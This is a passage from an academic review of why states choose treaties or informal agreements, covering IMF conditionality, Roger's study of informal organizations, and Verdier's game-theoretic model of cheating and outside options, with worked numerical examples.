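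Stone tested the theory on the IMF's records for 96 countries that took part in its programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on public debt, and counted how many applied to each country at a time. The average was six. If the United States intervenes as a favour to its friends, its influence should reduce the number, but only in countries that matter to Washington and need the money badly, because a government will save such a favour for an emergency. If IMF officials instead want to extend their own power, the neediest borrowers should face the most conditions. Stone found the pattern expected from American intervention, not the one expected from officials seeking power. In ordinary cases, the IMF adapted its conditions to local circumstances without American interference.

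Related studies support this. Dreher and his co-authors examined up to 314 IMF loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. They measured political importance by whether a country held a temporary seat on the Security Council, because the timing of a seat has little to do with a government's economic troubles. Countries with a seat received about 30 percent fewer loan conditions. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, followed 53 countries month by month from 1990 to 2000. When countries with influential patrons broke their promises, the IMF suspended their loans for shorter periods, although it suspended them more often.

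This is good evidence that powerful states bend the rules of a formal organization, and it suggests that a treaty protects a weak state less than its text indicates. It is weaker evidence about why states choose informal agreements, because a treaty established the IMF and its members have never replaced it with an informal arrangement.

The WTO is a recent example of what can happen when a leading state is less restrained. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, leaving it unable to hear cases since December 2019. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute procedure for appeals among themselves. The Trump administration has since imposed steep tariffs on much of the world. Many observers consider the tariffs an attack that the WTO may not survive, but Howse (2026) argues that it is resilient enough to do so and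 to evolve.

### Do weak states prefer law?

Stone's theory implies that weak states should prefer formal rules. In *Controlling Institutions*, he writes that informal mechanisms exist mainly to serve the powerful, while formal rules generally protect the weak. A treaty gives a small state a text to invoke and sometimes a judge to hear its case, whereas informal bargaining favors states with information, contacts and money. Steinberg's work on the WTO's Appellate Body supports this view. He found that developing countries had joined together to block proposals that would have reduced the Body's independence.

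Developing countries had at first fiercely resisted the stronger system for settling disputes when the WTO was being negotiated, because they expected to lose most of the cases. Stone thinks they were right, because a court enforces whatever the rules contain, and the United States and Europe had largely written the rules. But once the rules were in place, an independent court was probably better for developing countries than one that the strongest members could control.

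Formal equality also helps a government less if it cannot attend the meetings. Many developing countries lack the staff to follow everything at the WTO, as *Trade-Related Agenda, Development and Equity (T.R.A.D.E.)* explains, so a consensus can form in their absence.

Stone collected several cases in which informality served weak states, although they complicate his theory. Vabulas and Snidal observed that weak states create many informal groups of their own to bargain together, for instance in trade talks. Kevin Morrison studied the part of the World Bank that gives grants to poor countries. In the 1980s, poor countries with a seat on its board received more money than others, presumably because their directors had better information and contacts. This informal advantage disappeared after the United States and other strong donor states insisted on reform and the Bank adopted a formal rule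 tying grants to written evaluations of each country's performance.

Mareike Kleine found that European governments informally make concessions to any government that faces serious trouble at home over a law, and she found no sign that large states benefit more. Stone replied that Kleine had studied routine laws, and that power might matter more in a crisis such as the eurozone bailouts. The two views are compatible if governments save their power for the matters they care about most, as Stone's theory of the IMF predicts.

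Outside options can even make a weaker state more willing to sign treaties. Anastassia Obydenkova and Alexander Libman studied the Commonwealth of Independent States, which Russia and other former Soviet republics founded in 1991. After controlling for how democratic the members were, they found that those with more advanced market reforms and more energy of their own signed more of its agreements. Such countries could please Russia by signing without becoming dependent on it. This finding doesn't fit a simple rule that states with good alternatives avoid treaties. But many of these treaties were largely symbolic, and the members were deciding whether to sign a text, not whether to make it binding.

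Whether a weak state prefers law therefore depends on what the rules would say, who would apply them and how the state would fare without them. It has the most reason to want law when a strong state would otherwise decide each case as it pleased, and the least when the law would bind it to terms the strong state had dictated.

### Independent agencies and domestic opponents

Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, considers both power between states and politics inside them. In his account, each government first decides which form it prefers, and the governments then bargain over any differences.

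A state's preference depends on who leads the talks. Roger expects elected politicians to favour treaties, which bring prestige and are hard for a successor to undo, but to turn to informal arrangements when opponents at home could block ratification. Independent agencies, such as central banks and financial regulators, favour informality from the start because it keeps legislators and diplomats out of their affairs. If both sides want the same form, power hardly matters. For example, central bankers and regulators agreed on an informal approach when they created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the 1970s. If the sides differ, Roger expects the form to be closer to the preference of the state that can more easily do without an agreement or threaten to make the others worse off.

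He tested this on 90 organizations that 25 rich democracies founded among themselves between 1950 and 2005. He counted an organization as informal if its founders used a non-binding instrument. Using lists of the delegates at each negotiation, he scored each delegate +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 if they did not. He averaged the scores within each delegation, then added up the averages, weighting each by the size of the country's economy, his proxy for bargaining power. For example, suppose one country has 80 percent of the combined economy and sends ten delegates, eight of them from agencies. Its average is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. The other country sends four delegates, one of them from an agency, and averages (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5. The total is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.38, which is positive, so the agencies have more influence overall.

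Roger measured domestic constraints with an index of how many political actors can block a policy change, and weighted it in the same way. He added seven measures of the problem the states faced, taken from theories that explain form by its advantages and disadvantages. Four of the nine factors had a statistically detectable effect. The table shows how the chance that an organization is informal changes when each factor rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between cases.

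| Factor | Change in the chance of informality |
|---|---|
| Independent agencies lead the talks | about +20 percent |
| Strong domestic constraints | about +13 percent |
| More opportunity to cheat | about −15 percent |
| Greater need for secrecy | about −9 percent |

Cost-based theories correctly predict that states will prefer formal organizations where cheating is a greater danger. They also predict that secrecy will favour informality, but Roger found the opposite. He measured the need for secrecy crudely, by assuming that every organization dealing with security or money has it. His result also fits poorly with the large share of security bodies among Vabulas and Snidal's informal organizations.

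The effect of domestic constraints does not clearly favour Roger's explanation over Lipson's, because Lipson had already listed the wish to avoid ratification among the reasons for informality. The role of independent agencies is more distinctive, but agencies may lead on subjects that already suit informal cooperation. To allow for this, Roger compared organizations that were alike in domestic constraints, secrecy and the opportunity to cheat. Those in which agencies played an above-average role were still 27 to 35 percentage points more likely to be informal, depending on the method. However, the highest estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect, and the agencies may have led on subjects that differed in other ways.

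The study offers less support for the theory's claims about power between states. Roger built his measures on the assumption that large economies count for more, and he did not report whether the results would be weaker without it. He separately tested whether the presence of the United States, Britain or France made informality more likely and found no clear effect. He also had no measure of what each state could have obtained without an agreement.

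### When a treaty fails

Some informal agreements exist because negotiators tried to write a treaty and failed. At the Rio summit in 1992, the United States and other rich countries wanted a binding convention on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected to international control over forests on their own territory, and the negotiators settled for the non-binding Forest Principles. In 2009, many governments went to Copenhagen hoping for a climate treaty and left with a short accord that the conference "took note" of but did not adopt.

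Roger's example is the International Trade Organization, which governments designed in the 1940s. It met strong opposition in the United States, so American officials built up the GATT in its place. European states might have preferred something more formal, but they depended on the American economy and had to accept the change. The GATT was still a binding treaty, but it lacked the formal organization its founders had planned. The case therefore shows how a weaker institution can replace a stronger one, not how an informal agreement can replace a treaty.

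Failed treaties are a problem for any theory that infers a state's preferences from the form of its agreements. The Forest Principles are informal, but the rich countries did not want them to be, and the text alone would not reveal this. Large datasets hide the problem too. Roger's includes only organizations that came into being, so it leaves out negotiations that produced nothing and treats an informal body that everyone wanted the same as one that governments rescued from a failed negotiation. To tell those two kinds of body apart, a researcher needs to know who proposed a treaty, who refused it and what each would have done without any agreement.

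Outside options matter in these failures as well. Malaysia could continue to export timber without a forest convention, so the rich countries had to choose between a non-binding text and no agreement. Malaysia needed much less power to prevent a treaty than the United States and Europe needed to impose the WTO agreements, because it only had to be content with the existing situation, while they had to be able to make that situation worse for every state that refused.

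## How can an informal agreement survive the temptation to cheat?

Outside options help determine whose preferred form prevails, but a government that has obtained an informal agreement still has to worry that its partner will cheat. Verdier calls this problem the dilemma of informal governance. Cost-based theories explain informality as a way to avoid the slow, expensive work of making a treaty. But governments accept that work because it gives them some protection against cheating. A government that consults its ministries and wins over its legislature shows its partners that it means to keep its word, and its legal duty under the treaty gives them grounds to retaliate if it does not. A government that chooses an informal agreement to avoid this work seems to give up the protection too.

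Earlier scholars often answered that informal agreements work among "like-minded" states, but they did not specify how similar the states' aims must be. Stone's theory avoids the dilemma because it concerns a dominant state that others allow to bend the rules. Verdier looked for an answer for states of comparable power in a game that two such states play repeatedly.

### A game of taking turns

One state, the initiator, proposes an agreement, and the other, the respondent, accepts or refuses it. In each round, each state can either insist on its own way or give way to the other. For example, two states trying to stop weapons shipments might face this choice when one asks the other to search a friendly country's ship. The table gives both payoffs, with the initiator's first.

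| | Respondent insists | Respondent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Initiator insists** | 0, 0 | f, −b |
| **Initiator gives way** | −b, f | 0, 0 |

A state that gets its way gains f, and the state that gives way loses b, which can differ between the two states. If both insist or both give way, neither gains anything. They do best by taking turns, so their agreement lists the situations in which each may insist. A state cheats if it insists when it is the other's turn.

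The temptation to cheat depends on b. If b is positive, a state does better in any single round by insisting, whatever the other state does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If b is negative, the state gains something even when it gives way. Verdier calls such a state a harmony type, and it prefers to cooperate even when cheating would go unpunished.

The game has three more quantities:

- β is the initiator's share of the turns, so the respondent's share is 1 − β.
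- α is the agreement's precision, meaning the chance that it clearly settles whose turn it is. In an unclear situation both states insist and get nothing.
- δ, the discount factor, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. A higher δ means a more patient state.

As a worked example, let f = 4, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and let the agreement be perfectly precise, so that α = 1. A respondent that always cooperates gains 4 in half of the rounds and pays b in the other half, which averages 2 − 0.5b per round. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Cooperating for good is therefore worth

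10 × (2 − 0.5b) = 20 − 5b.

Now suppose that nothing punishes cheating and neither state can leave. A respondent that always insists gains 4 in half of the rounds and never loses b, because the initiator keeps giving way. This is worth 10 × 2 = 20. Cooperating is at least as good only if 20 − 5b ≥ 20, so only states with b ≤ 0 cooperate. A respondent with b = 1 would get 15 by cooperating and 20 by cheating.

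### What a treaty adds

Under a treaty in Verdier's model, both states insist for one round after a breach and then return to taking turns. This requires no court or police force, but the states must agree on what counts as a breach and how long the punishment lasts, or they could go on punishing each other indefinitely. Punishing is in the initiator's interest, because failing to punish would only delay the return to cooperation.

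Let D be what a respondent can expect if it always cheats. In half of the rounds it is the respondent's own turn, so it gains 4 and faces the same prospects one round later, worth 0.9D today. In the other half it cheats, gets nothing, gets nothing again during the punishment, and starts afresh after two rounds, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × D = 0.81D. So

D = 0.5 × (4 + 0.9D) + 0.5 × 0.81D = 2 + 0.855D,

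and D = 2 / 0.145 ≈ 13.79. Cooperating is better as long as 20 − 5b is at least 13.79, which means b ≤ 1.24. A respondent with b = 1 now cooperates, because it would get 15 instead of 13.79.

Verdier's first proposition generalizes this result. There is always a positive limit on b below which both states keep a treaty, and the limit rises as the agreement becomes more precise and the states more patient. The exact limit depends on his assumption that punishment lasts one round. If punishment lasted two rounds, cheating in this example would be worth only 10.78 and the limit would rise to 1.84.

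### Why a treaty keeps cheats out

So far, the model has assumed that each state knows what kind of partner it faces, but governments rarely know this. Verdier observes that Washington cannot be certain that Moscow prefers an Iran without nuclear weapons, and that Moscow cannot be certain that a future US Congress will not want a nuclear deterrent for Poland. He therefore assumes that only the respondent knows its b. Everyone knows that the initiator is a harmony type. In the worked example, the respondent's b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3.

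Verdier's second proposition is that a treaty can sort cooperative respondents from cheats before the game begins. The initiator proposes an entry cost, which represents the time and political effort needed to negotiate and ratify the treaty. Both states bear it if the respondent accepts, and both get nothing if the respondent refuses. The initiator looks for the smallest entry cost that will keep cheats out.

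A respondent that intends to cheat expects 13.79 from the treaty, whatever its b, because it never gives way. An entry cost of 13.79 therefore cancels its expected gain. A cooperative respondent expects 20 − 5b, which is more than 13.79 whenever b is below 1.24. With b = 0, for example, it keeps 20 − 13.79 = 6.21, and with b = 1 it keeps 1.21. At an entry cost of exactly 13.79, a respondent that intends to cheat is indifferent, and Verdier assumes that it stays out. At any higher cost, it would lose by joining.

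Both kinds of respondent face the same entry cost, unlike in the earlier example of bases open to inspection, where a dishonest state faced a higher one. The cost works as a signal here because a cooperative state gains more from the treaty. It also takes up more than half of the 10 × (2 + 0.5) = 25 that an initiator with b = −1 can expect from a cooperative partner, leaving 11.21.

An informal agreement has no entry cost, so every respondent accepts it, regardless of intentions. The initiator therefore learns nothing about a respondent's intentions from its acceptance. Cheating may damage a government's standing at home and abroad, but Verdier regards these penalties as too indirect and unreliable to count on. Lipson and Guzman, by contrast, treated reputation as central.

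The initiator learns what kind of respondent it faces only when the respondent cheats, and without an outside option it can then do little to stop it. With b = −1, the initiator still gains 1 whenever it gives way, which is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 over the game. Leaving would bring it nothing, so it stays and the respondent exploits it indefinitely. Verdier does not regard this as cooperation of any kind, and he doubts it could last in practice because exploitation would gradually wear the initiator down.

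### The threat to find another partner

Verdier compares formal and informal agreements to marriage and informal relationships. A couple who marry pay for a ring and a wedding, and they face a costly divorce if they chose badly, so people have reason not to marry lightly. An unmarried couple usually lack the legal protection of marriage, but either partner can leave, which deters mistreatment or ends it. They also need to know less about each other at the start. An unhappy partner does not have to establish whether the cause was the other person or bad luck, and can leave simply because they expect to do better with someone else.

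The third proposition applies this idea to states. The initiator follows the agreement, watches the respondent, and moves to a new partner if it concludes that the respondent is a cheat. It gives no formal warning and imposes no agreed penalty. How well this works depends on whether the respondent can also find a new partner.

Suppose that it can. Once the initiator has left, potential partners conclude that a state which cheated a known cooperator will cheat them too. Only harmony types, half of all states in the example, will still give way to it. With one of these, the respondent can cheat as profitably as before, which is worth D. With any other partner, both insist, neither gains anything, and they part after one round. Let S be the value of starting again after a break-up:

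S = 0.5 × D + 0.5 × 0.9S,

which gives S ≈ 0.909D. The value of cheating on the initiator and then moving on is

D = 0.5 × (4 + 0.9D) + 0.5 × 0.9S ≈ 2 + 0.859D,

so D ≈ 14.19 and S ≈ 12.90. Cooperating is better if 20 − 5b ≥ 14.19, which means b ≤ 1.16.

When the initiator's turn comes, a respondent with b = 1 can save 1 today by insisting. But the value of its future then falls from 15, if cooperation continues, to 12.90, if it has to look for another partner. In today's terms, that loss is 0.9 × (15 − 12.90) ≈ 1.89, which is more than the 1 it would save, so it gives way. A respondent with b = 2 would get only 10 by cooperating for good, so it cheats and looks for another partner.

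If only the initiator can leave, the respondent gets nothing more once the initiator has caught it cheating. Verdier compares this to a permanent punishment for a single offence. He gives no formula for the case, but his set-up implies one:

D = 0.5 × (4 + 0.9D) + 0.5 × 0 = 2 + 0.45D.

This gives D ≈ 3.64, so the respondent cooperates if b ≤ 3.27, which is true of every state in the example. Because costs are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the share of respondents that cooperate is (L + 3)/6, where L is the limit on b, capped at 100 percent.

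| Arrangement | Value of cheating | Highest b that cooperates | Share that cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, neither state can leave | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Treaty with one round of punishment | 13.79 | 1.24 | 71% |
| Informal, both can find new partners | 14.19 | 1.16 | 69% |
| Informal, only the initiator can leave | 3.64 | 3.27 | 100% |

When both sides have outside options, an informal agreement restrains almost as many states as a treaty does, and the small difference depends on the assumed length of the punishment. The two differ more in what the remaining states do. The 29 percent that would break the treaty never join it, while the 31 percent that would break the informal agreement accept it and cheat until the initiator leaves.

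The initiator may still prefer the informal agreement, because it avoids the entry cost. Let N be what an initiator with b = −1 expects from a partner of unknown type. A cooperator is worth 25. A cheat brings in about 0.91 before the initiator discovers the cheating, and the initiator then starts again, which is worth 0.82N in today's terms because of the delay. So

N = 0.69 × 25 + 0.31 × (0.91 + 0.82N),

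and N is about 23.5, compared with 11.21 under the treaty. In this example, it costs the initiator much less to meet an occasional cheat than to screen every partner in advance.

Patience matters more for the informal agreement than for the treaty. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the treaty's limit on b falls from 1.24 to 0.80, while the informal limit with options on both sides falls from 1.16 to 0.57. A government that expects to lose office soon or faces a crisis may therefore be particularly likely to break an informal agreement, even when its partner could easily replace it.

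The number of potential partners matters less. Verdier calculates that it makes no difference how many outside options the states have, as long as each has at least one and they all have the same number.

### Which states count as like-minded

In Verdier's result, outside options make an informal agreement work only if the initiator is a harmony type, the respondent knows this, and the initiator can leave. If the respondent can also find new partners, the agreement includes only harmony types and mild Prisoner's Dilemma types, which are tempted to cheat but have a low enough b that the fear of losing the initiator restrains them. In the worked example, these mild types have b between 0 and 1.16 and make up about 19 percent of all respondents.

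The initiator's known character is essential because it makes the initiator hard to replace. If the respondent knew no more about the initiator than about other states, it would expect a new partner to be just as good and would not fear losing the initiator. A reputation for cooperating without compulsion invites exploitation when the initiator has no outside option, but gives it influence over the respondent once it can leave.

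Verdier uses this result to give "like-minded" a precise meaning. If the word only means that states want the same thing, it describes harmony, which makes cooperation unnecessary. Keohane (1984) drew this distinction between harmony and cooperation in *After Hegemony*. In harmony, each state's pursuit of its own interests automatically helps the others, as profit-seeking is supposed to do in an ideal competitive market. States cooperate by mutually adjusting policies that would otherwise conflict. Keohane thought harmony was rare in world politics. Even friendly countries that gain overall from trade quarrel over it, because some industries lose and demand protection.

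Verdier defines like-minded states as harmony types plus the mild Prisoner's Dilemma types that will cooperate with a harmony type that can leave. Whether a state is like-minded therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its aims. A respondent with b = 2 is like-minded if only the initiator can easily find another partner, but not if the respondent can. Informal agreements lack the signals the initiator would need to identify like-minded states in advance. The initiator can instead cooperate with an unknown state and leave if that state cheats.

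Domestic politics can lead a government to gain by giving way, as Verdier (2012) described in an earlier conference paper, *The Choice between Formal and Informal governance*. A factory whose pollution harms people in neighbouring countries may also harm people who live nearby. If these domestic victims are well organized, their government may want to restrict the pollution whatever other governments do. If only foreigners suffer, no one at home demands restraint, so the foreigners need a treaty. The US–Soviet rivalry is Verdier's example of a problem without domestic victims, because each side was united against the other.

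Verdier illustrates the difference with American tariffs on steel. In 1893 the American Iron and Steel Association asked Congress to keep them high, but farmers and others who wanted freer trade opposed it and prevailed in the tariff law of 1894. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted steel tariffs after the WTO ruled against them in a case brought by the European Union and seven other members. Foreign governments thus used a treaty to achieve what domestic opponents had achieved in the 1890s. Verdier treats cases like these as evidence that his argument is plausible, not as a test of whether it is correct.

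Such a government may still want an agreement, because if it tightens the rules for its own companies, it may ask other governments to do the same so that foreign rivals gain no advantage. It also has a reason to keep the agreement informal, since the companies that lose from the rules may be able to block a treaty in the legislature. The 2012 argument thus explained informal agreements among governments that would have acted anyway. The 2015 model extends the explanation to some governments that would cheat if they could do so without losing their partner.

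The earlier paper may also help explain how a government becomes known as a harmony type, though Verdier does not make this connection. Foreign governments cannot observe a leader's private intentions, but they can often see whether voters and organized groups are demanding the policy. Such pressure is only a rough guide, since it can fade or provoke opposition.

### Does uncertainty favour informal agreements?

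Lipson and many later writers argue that governments prefer informal agreements when the future is uncertain because they are easier to change. Verdier argues that uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to prefer them. He treats uncertainty as imprecision, since negotiators who cannot foresee events leave more situations unclear. In his example, the Proliferation Security Initiative, Russia and the United States seemed to agree that Iran and North Korea should not receive weapons of mass destruction, but the initiative left unclear what to do about shipments to Pakistan or Syria.

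Suppose half of all situations are unclear, so α = 0.5, and both states have b = 1 and keep the agreement. With full precision, cooperation would be worth 15 to each state. Here, each gains 4 in a quarter of the rounds and loses 1 in another quarter, for an average of 0.75 per round. The value of cooperation over the whole game depends on how the agreement deals with the unclear rounds.

- Under a treaty without a court, both states insist in an unclear round and then spend another round punishing each other. The value V satisfies V = 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9V + 0.5 × 0.81V, so V ≈ 5.17.
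- Under an informal agreement, they also get nothing in an unclear round, but no punishment follows. The value is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5.
- Under a treaty with a court, a third party decides one round later whose turn it was. Verdier multiplies the payoffs from a ruling by a factor τ, here 0.8, because a state that wins through a ruling gains less than one that its partner obeys willingly. The court is equally likely to favour either side (θ = 0.5). The value satisfies V = 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9V + 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.9V), so V ≈ 8.90.

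An informal agreement is thus better than a treaty without a court, because the states don't punish each other for misunderstandings. A treaty with a court is better still, and with these numbers it is better than an informal agreement whenever more than a fifth of situations are unclear. The value of 7.5 also assumes that both states keep the informal agreement, but without outside options, two states with b = 1 would cheat. Where nobody can leave and the states know each other's types, uncertainty favours informality only if they are harmony types and have no workable court. Verdier considers these conditions too restrictive to support the general claim.

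This comparison leaves out the cost of making a treaty and setting up a court, as Verdier acknowledges. His model with unknown types includes an entry cost, and there imprecision also changes which respondents cooperate. Under a treaty with a court, a respondent gets 0.25 × (4 − b) per round from clear situations and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (4 − b) = 0.18 × (4 − b) from rulings. Cooperating for good is therefore worth

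0.43 × (4 − b) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.81) ≈ 11.86 − 2.97b.

A respondent that always cheats also disobeys the rulings that go against it, and suffers a round of punishment each time:

D = 0.25 × (4 + 0.9D) + 0.25 × 0.81D + 0.45 × [0.5 × (3.2 + 0.9D) + 0.5 × 0.81D].

This simplifies to D = 1.72 + 0.812D, so D ≈ 9.16, and the treaty's limit on b falls from 1.24 to 0.91.

Under an informal agreement with options on both sides, cooperation is worth 10 × 0.25 × (4 − b) = 10 − 2.5b. An abandoned cheat takes longer to recognize an equally bad replacement, because an unclear round reveals nothing about a partner. If T is the value of being with such a partner, then T = 0.5 × 0.9S + 0.5 × 0.9T, so T ≈ 0.818S. Since S = 0.5D + 0.5T, starting again is now worth only S ≈ 0.846D. The value of cheating becomes

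D = 0.25 × (4 + 0.9D) + 0.25 × 0.9S + 0.5 × 0.9D ≈ 7.43,

and the limit on b is (10 − 7.43) / 2.5 ≈ 1.03.

At this level of imprecision, slightly more respondents keep the informal agreement than the treaty (67 percent compared with 65 percent). A round of punishment deters less than before because a round of cooperation is now worth less. Losing a good partner still does a cheater serious harm, because the cheater may be stuck with a bad one for longer.

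The treaty still gives a cooperative respondent more before it pays the entry cost. But for an initiator with b = −1, the treaty is worth about 5.7 after the entry cost, and the informal agreement about 11.2. With these numbers, the treaty becomes better for the initiator only when roughly four-fifths of situations are unclear. Verdier draws no general rule from such comparisons because the result depends on the values chosen. Here the informal agreement's advantage comes from the outside option and the lack of an entry cost, and the advantage is larger when nothing is uncertain, at 23.5 against 11.2.

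In *International Soft Law*, the legal scholars Guzman and Meyer consider a different kind of uncertainty, about whether a clear rule will become outdated. Changing a treaty often requires every member's consent, so one state can block the change. An informal agreement makes it easier for a state to depart openly from the old rule and invite the others to follow. Guzman and Meyer expect governments to value this when they doubt that today's rules will suit the future and that they could renegotiate them, and when one state or a small group can lead the change. They accept that informality also makes ordinary cheating easier.

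Nuclear trade with India is one example. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members controlled nuclear exports, had non-binding guidelines that ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India because India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted the required safeguards. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal with India without first going to the group, and Congress amended American law to allow it. Many members objected, but in September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade.

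Verdier's reasoning counts against the claim that informality is the best response to unclear rules, but governments may still choose it because they expect to need different rules later. In his game, the gains and costs never change, and the states know in advance how many situations will be unclear. He concedes that this is a limited form of uncertainty which excludes events that nobody imagined. The game also does not distinguish a state that breaks a rule in order to change it from one that only wants to exploit its partner.

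Koremenos (2005) argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that governments can protect themselves against unforeseen events by limiting how long a treaty lasts. In the random sample of treaties used in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a fixed duration. A government that fears being bound by an outdated rule can therefore sign a treaty for a few years instead of avoiding one altogether.

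Evidence from treaties also supports Verdier's view that governments use third parties to handle uncertainty. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of international agreements delegate some task, most often settling disputes. States turned to outside courts and tribunals more often when they faced uncertainty or an enforcement problem, and when the parties were more numerous or more varied. However, the data come from the UN Treaty Series, so they cover only governments that chose a treaty and don't measure how many others responded to uncertainty by making an informal agreement.

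A court is also not always available. Verdier notes that the parties may fail to find a third party they both trust, or may be unwilling to risk an adverse ruling. He attributes the American refusal to join the International Criminal Court to fear that it would prosecute American soldiers. Awad and Riquelme (2024) identify another obstacle in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, which models states that want to coordinate their policies but disagree about which policy is best. Delegating to an international organization helps them coordinate, but it also gives each state a stronger reason to misrepresent its preferences to sway the organization. In the model, states delegate only if their aims are close enough and they already know each other's preferences fairly well. If this holds more generally, the states in Verdier's game that know least about their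 partners would often have to do without a court, and an informal agreement compares much better with a treaty that lacks one.

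## Can better outside options also undermine informal cooperation?

A state can protect itself from a cheating partner by leaving, but the cheating state can also leave, and it loses little from being abandoned if it can easily find a new partner. Economists have studied this problem in repeated games in which players can change partners, and their results are less favourable to informal cooperation than Verdier's.

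### Cheating one partner after another

In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008) modelled a large population in which random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, either partner can leave and meet someone new, who knows nothing about the previous relationship. They proved that such a population cannot settle into cooperating from the first round of every relationship. If everyone else did so, a player could do better than the others by cheating each new partner once and leaving.

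The earlier missile example illustrates this. Two states get 3 each if both keep the limit and 1 each if both cheat, while a state that cheats a compliant partner gets 5. Suppose a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 today, so that a payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 10. Cooperating forever is worth 3 × 10 = 30. If a state has only one possible partner, who responds to cheating by never cooperating again, cheating is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If it can find a new and trusting partner every round, cheating is worth 5 × 10 = 50.

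Cooperation can survive if new partners always withhold cooperation at first. If they do so for two rounds, a fresh start is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 26.2. A state that cheats an established partner then gets 5 + 0.9 × 26.2 ≈ 28.6, which is less than the 30 it would get by continuing to cooperate. One round is not quite enough, because cheating would be worth 30.2. These figures leave out the original model's assumption that partnerships can also end by accident. With two rounds of waiting, states also have to be more patient than they would with a fixed partner, needing a discount factor of at least 0.62 instead of 0.5.

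Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, found that partners who know nothing of each other's past begin with a testing phase. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, explain that a costly gift at the start of a relationship, or difficulty in finding a partner, can have the same effect as this slow start. Suppose that a state without a partner gets nothing and has a 50 percent chance of finding one in each round. With the missile payoffs, a fresh search is worth about 27.3 and cheating about 29.5, so states cooperate from the first round. Cooperation fails if the chance of finding a partner rises above about 56 percent. At 80 percent, for example, cheating is worth about 31.3.

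The effort of making a treaty could also discourage cheating, because a state that broke one treaty would have to repeat that effort to make another. An informal agreement avoids this effort, so it lacks this deterrent.

Any two partners would gain by skipping the slow start as long as everyone else kept to it, but if all pairs skipped it, players could again leave their partners without penalty. Ghosh and Ray solve this problem by assuming that some players are habitual cheats. Partners who cannot tell whether they have met one prefer to begin with little at stake. But if habitual cheats are too rare, new partners trust each other too quickly and the arrangement collapses. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found another solution, in which some players cooperate at once and others hold back at first. In their numerical example, about 88 percent of the players looking for a partner cooperate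 at once, and everyone does better than if all of them held back.

### What a known cooperator changes

This problem does not arise in Verdier's game because a respondent that cheats cannot easily replace an initiator known to be a harmony type. Verdier also assumes that every state can observe all moves, so a cheat in the worked example could exploit only half of its possible new partners.

Changing that half shows how much depends on the cheat's alternatives. As before, b is what a state loses by giving way.

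| New partners the cheat can exploit | Value of cheating | Highest b that cooperates | Respondents that cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.81 | 2.04 | 84% |
| 50% | 14.19 | 1.16 | 69% |
| 75% | 17.46 | 0.51 | 58% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, a respondent that cheats finds every new partner as useful as the initiator was. Only harmony-type respondents keep the agreement, and they would have cooperated anyway. So even in Verdier's game, better alternatives for the respondent weaken informal cooperation.

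Verdier notes that the difference between a known initiator and unknown alternatives makes his game solvable. That is a good reason for a modeller to assume this difference, but it is not evidence that real governments know which of their partners would cooperate without compulsion.

In *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, Rob and Yang (2006) model a population in which some players always cooperate, some always cheat and some are self-interested, doing whatever benefits them most. No one can see which kind a new partner is. The self-interested players cooperate from the first round only if the share of players who always cheat is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, a player who cheats soon finds another good partner, and if it is too large, good partners are so hard to find that looking for one is not worth the losses along the way.

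The missile payoffs illustrate the range. The table compares a state that cooperates with every new partner with one that cheats its next partner and then cooperates again. Partners leave after any cheating.

| Habitual cheats among possible partners | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating the next partner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 70% | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 10.5 |

Cooperation is the better choice when about 60 to 93 percent of possible partners are cheats. Informal cooperation can therefore survive without a known harmony type, but it then depends on good partners being scarce, which gives states a reason to keep the ones they have. If reliable partners were plentiful, states would have less reason to cooperate.

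### Unwritten contracts between firms

Firms face a similar problem when they make promises that no court can enforce. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) considers a buyer that promises its supplier a bonus for high quality. Both can see the quality but neither can prove it to a judge, so the buyer pays only if the future relationship is worth more to it than the bonus. The supplier is better protected if it owns the equipment, because it can then sell the goods elsewhere if the buyer breaks the promise. But ownership also tempts the supplier to work on making the goods attractive to other buyers only to improve its bargaining position. A government might likewise spend money on building ties with a second partner mainly to gain bargaining power over the first.

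A good alternative can also make the promise worthless from the start. Suppose that an unwritten deal brings a company 10 a year and that the company could save 27 once by breaking its word. It would then have to rely on an ordinary written contract worth F a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 10 − F in every later year costs it 9 × (10 − F) today. The company keeps its word if this is at least 27, so F can be at most 7. If the written contract is worth 8, nobody can believe the promise and the company has to settle for 8. If the written contract were worth only 7, the company could have the unwritten deal and earn 10.

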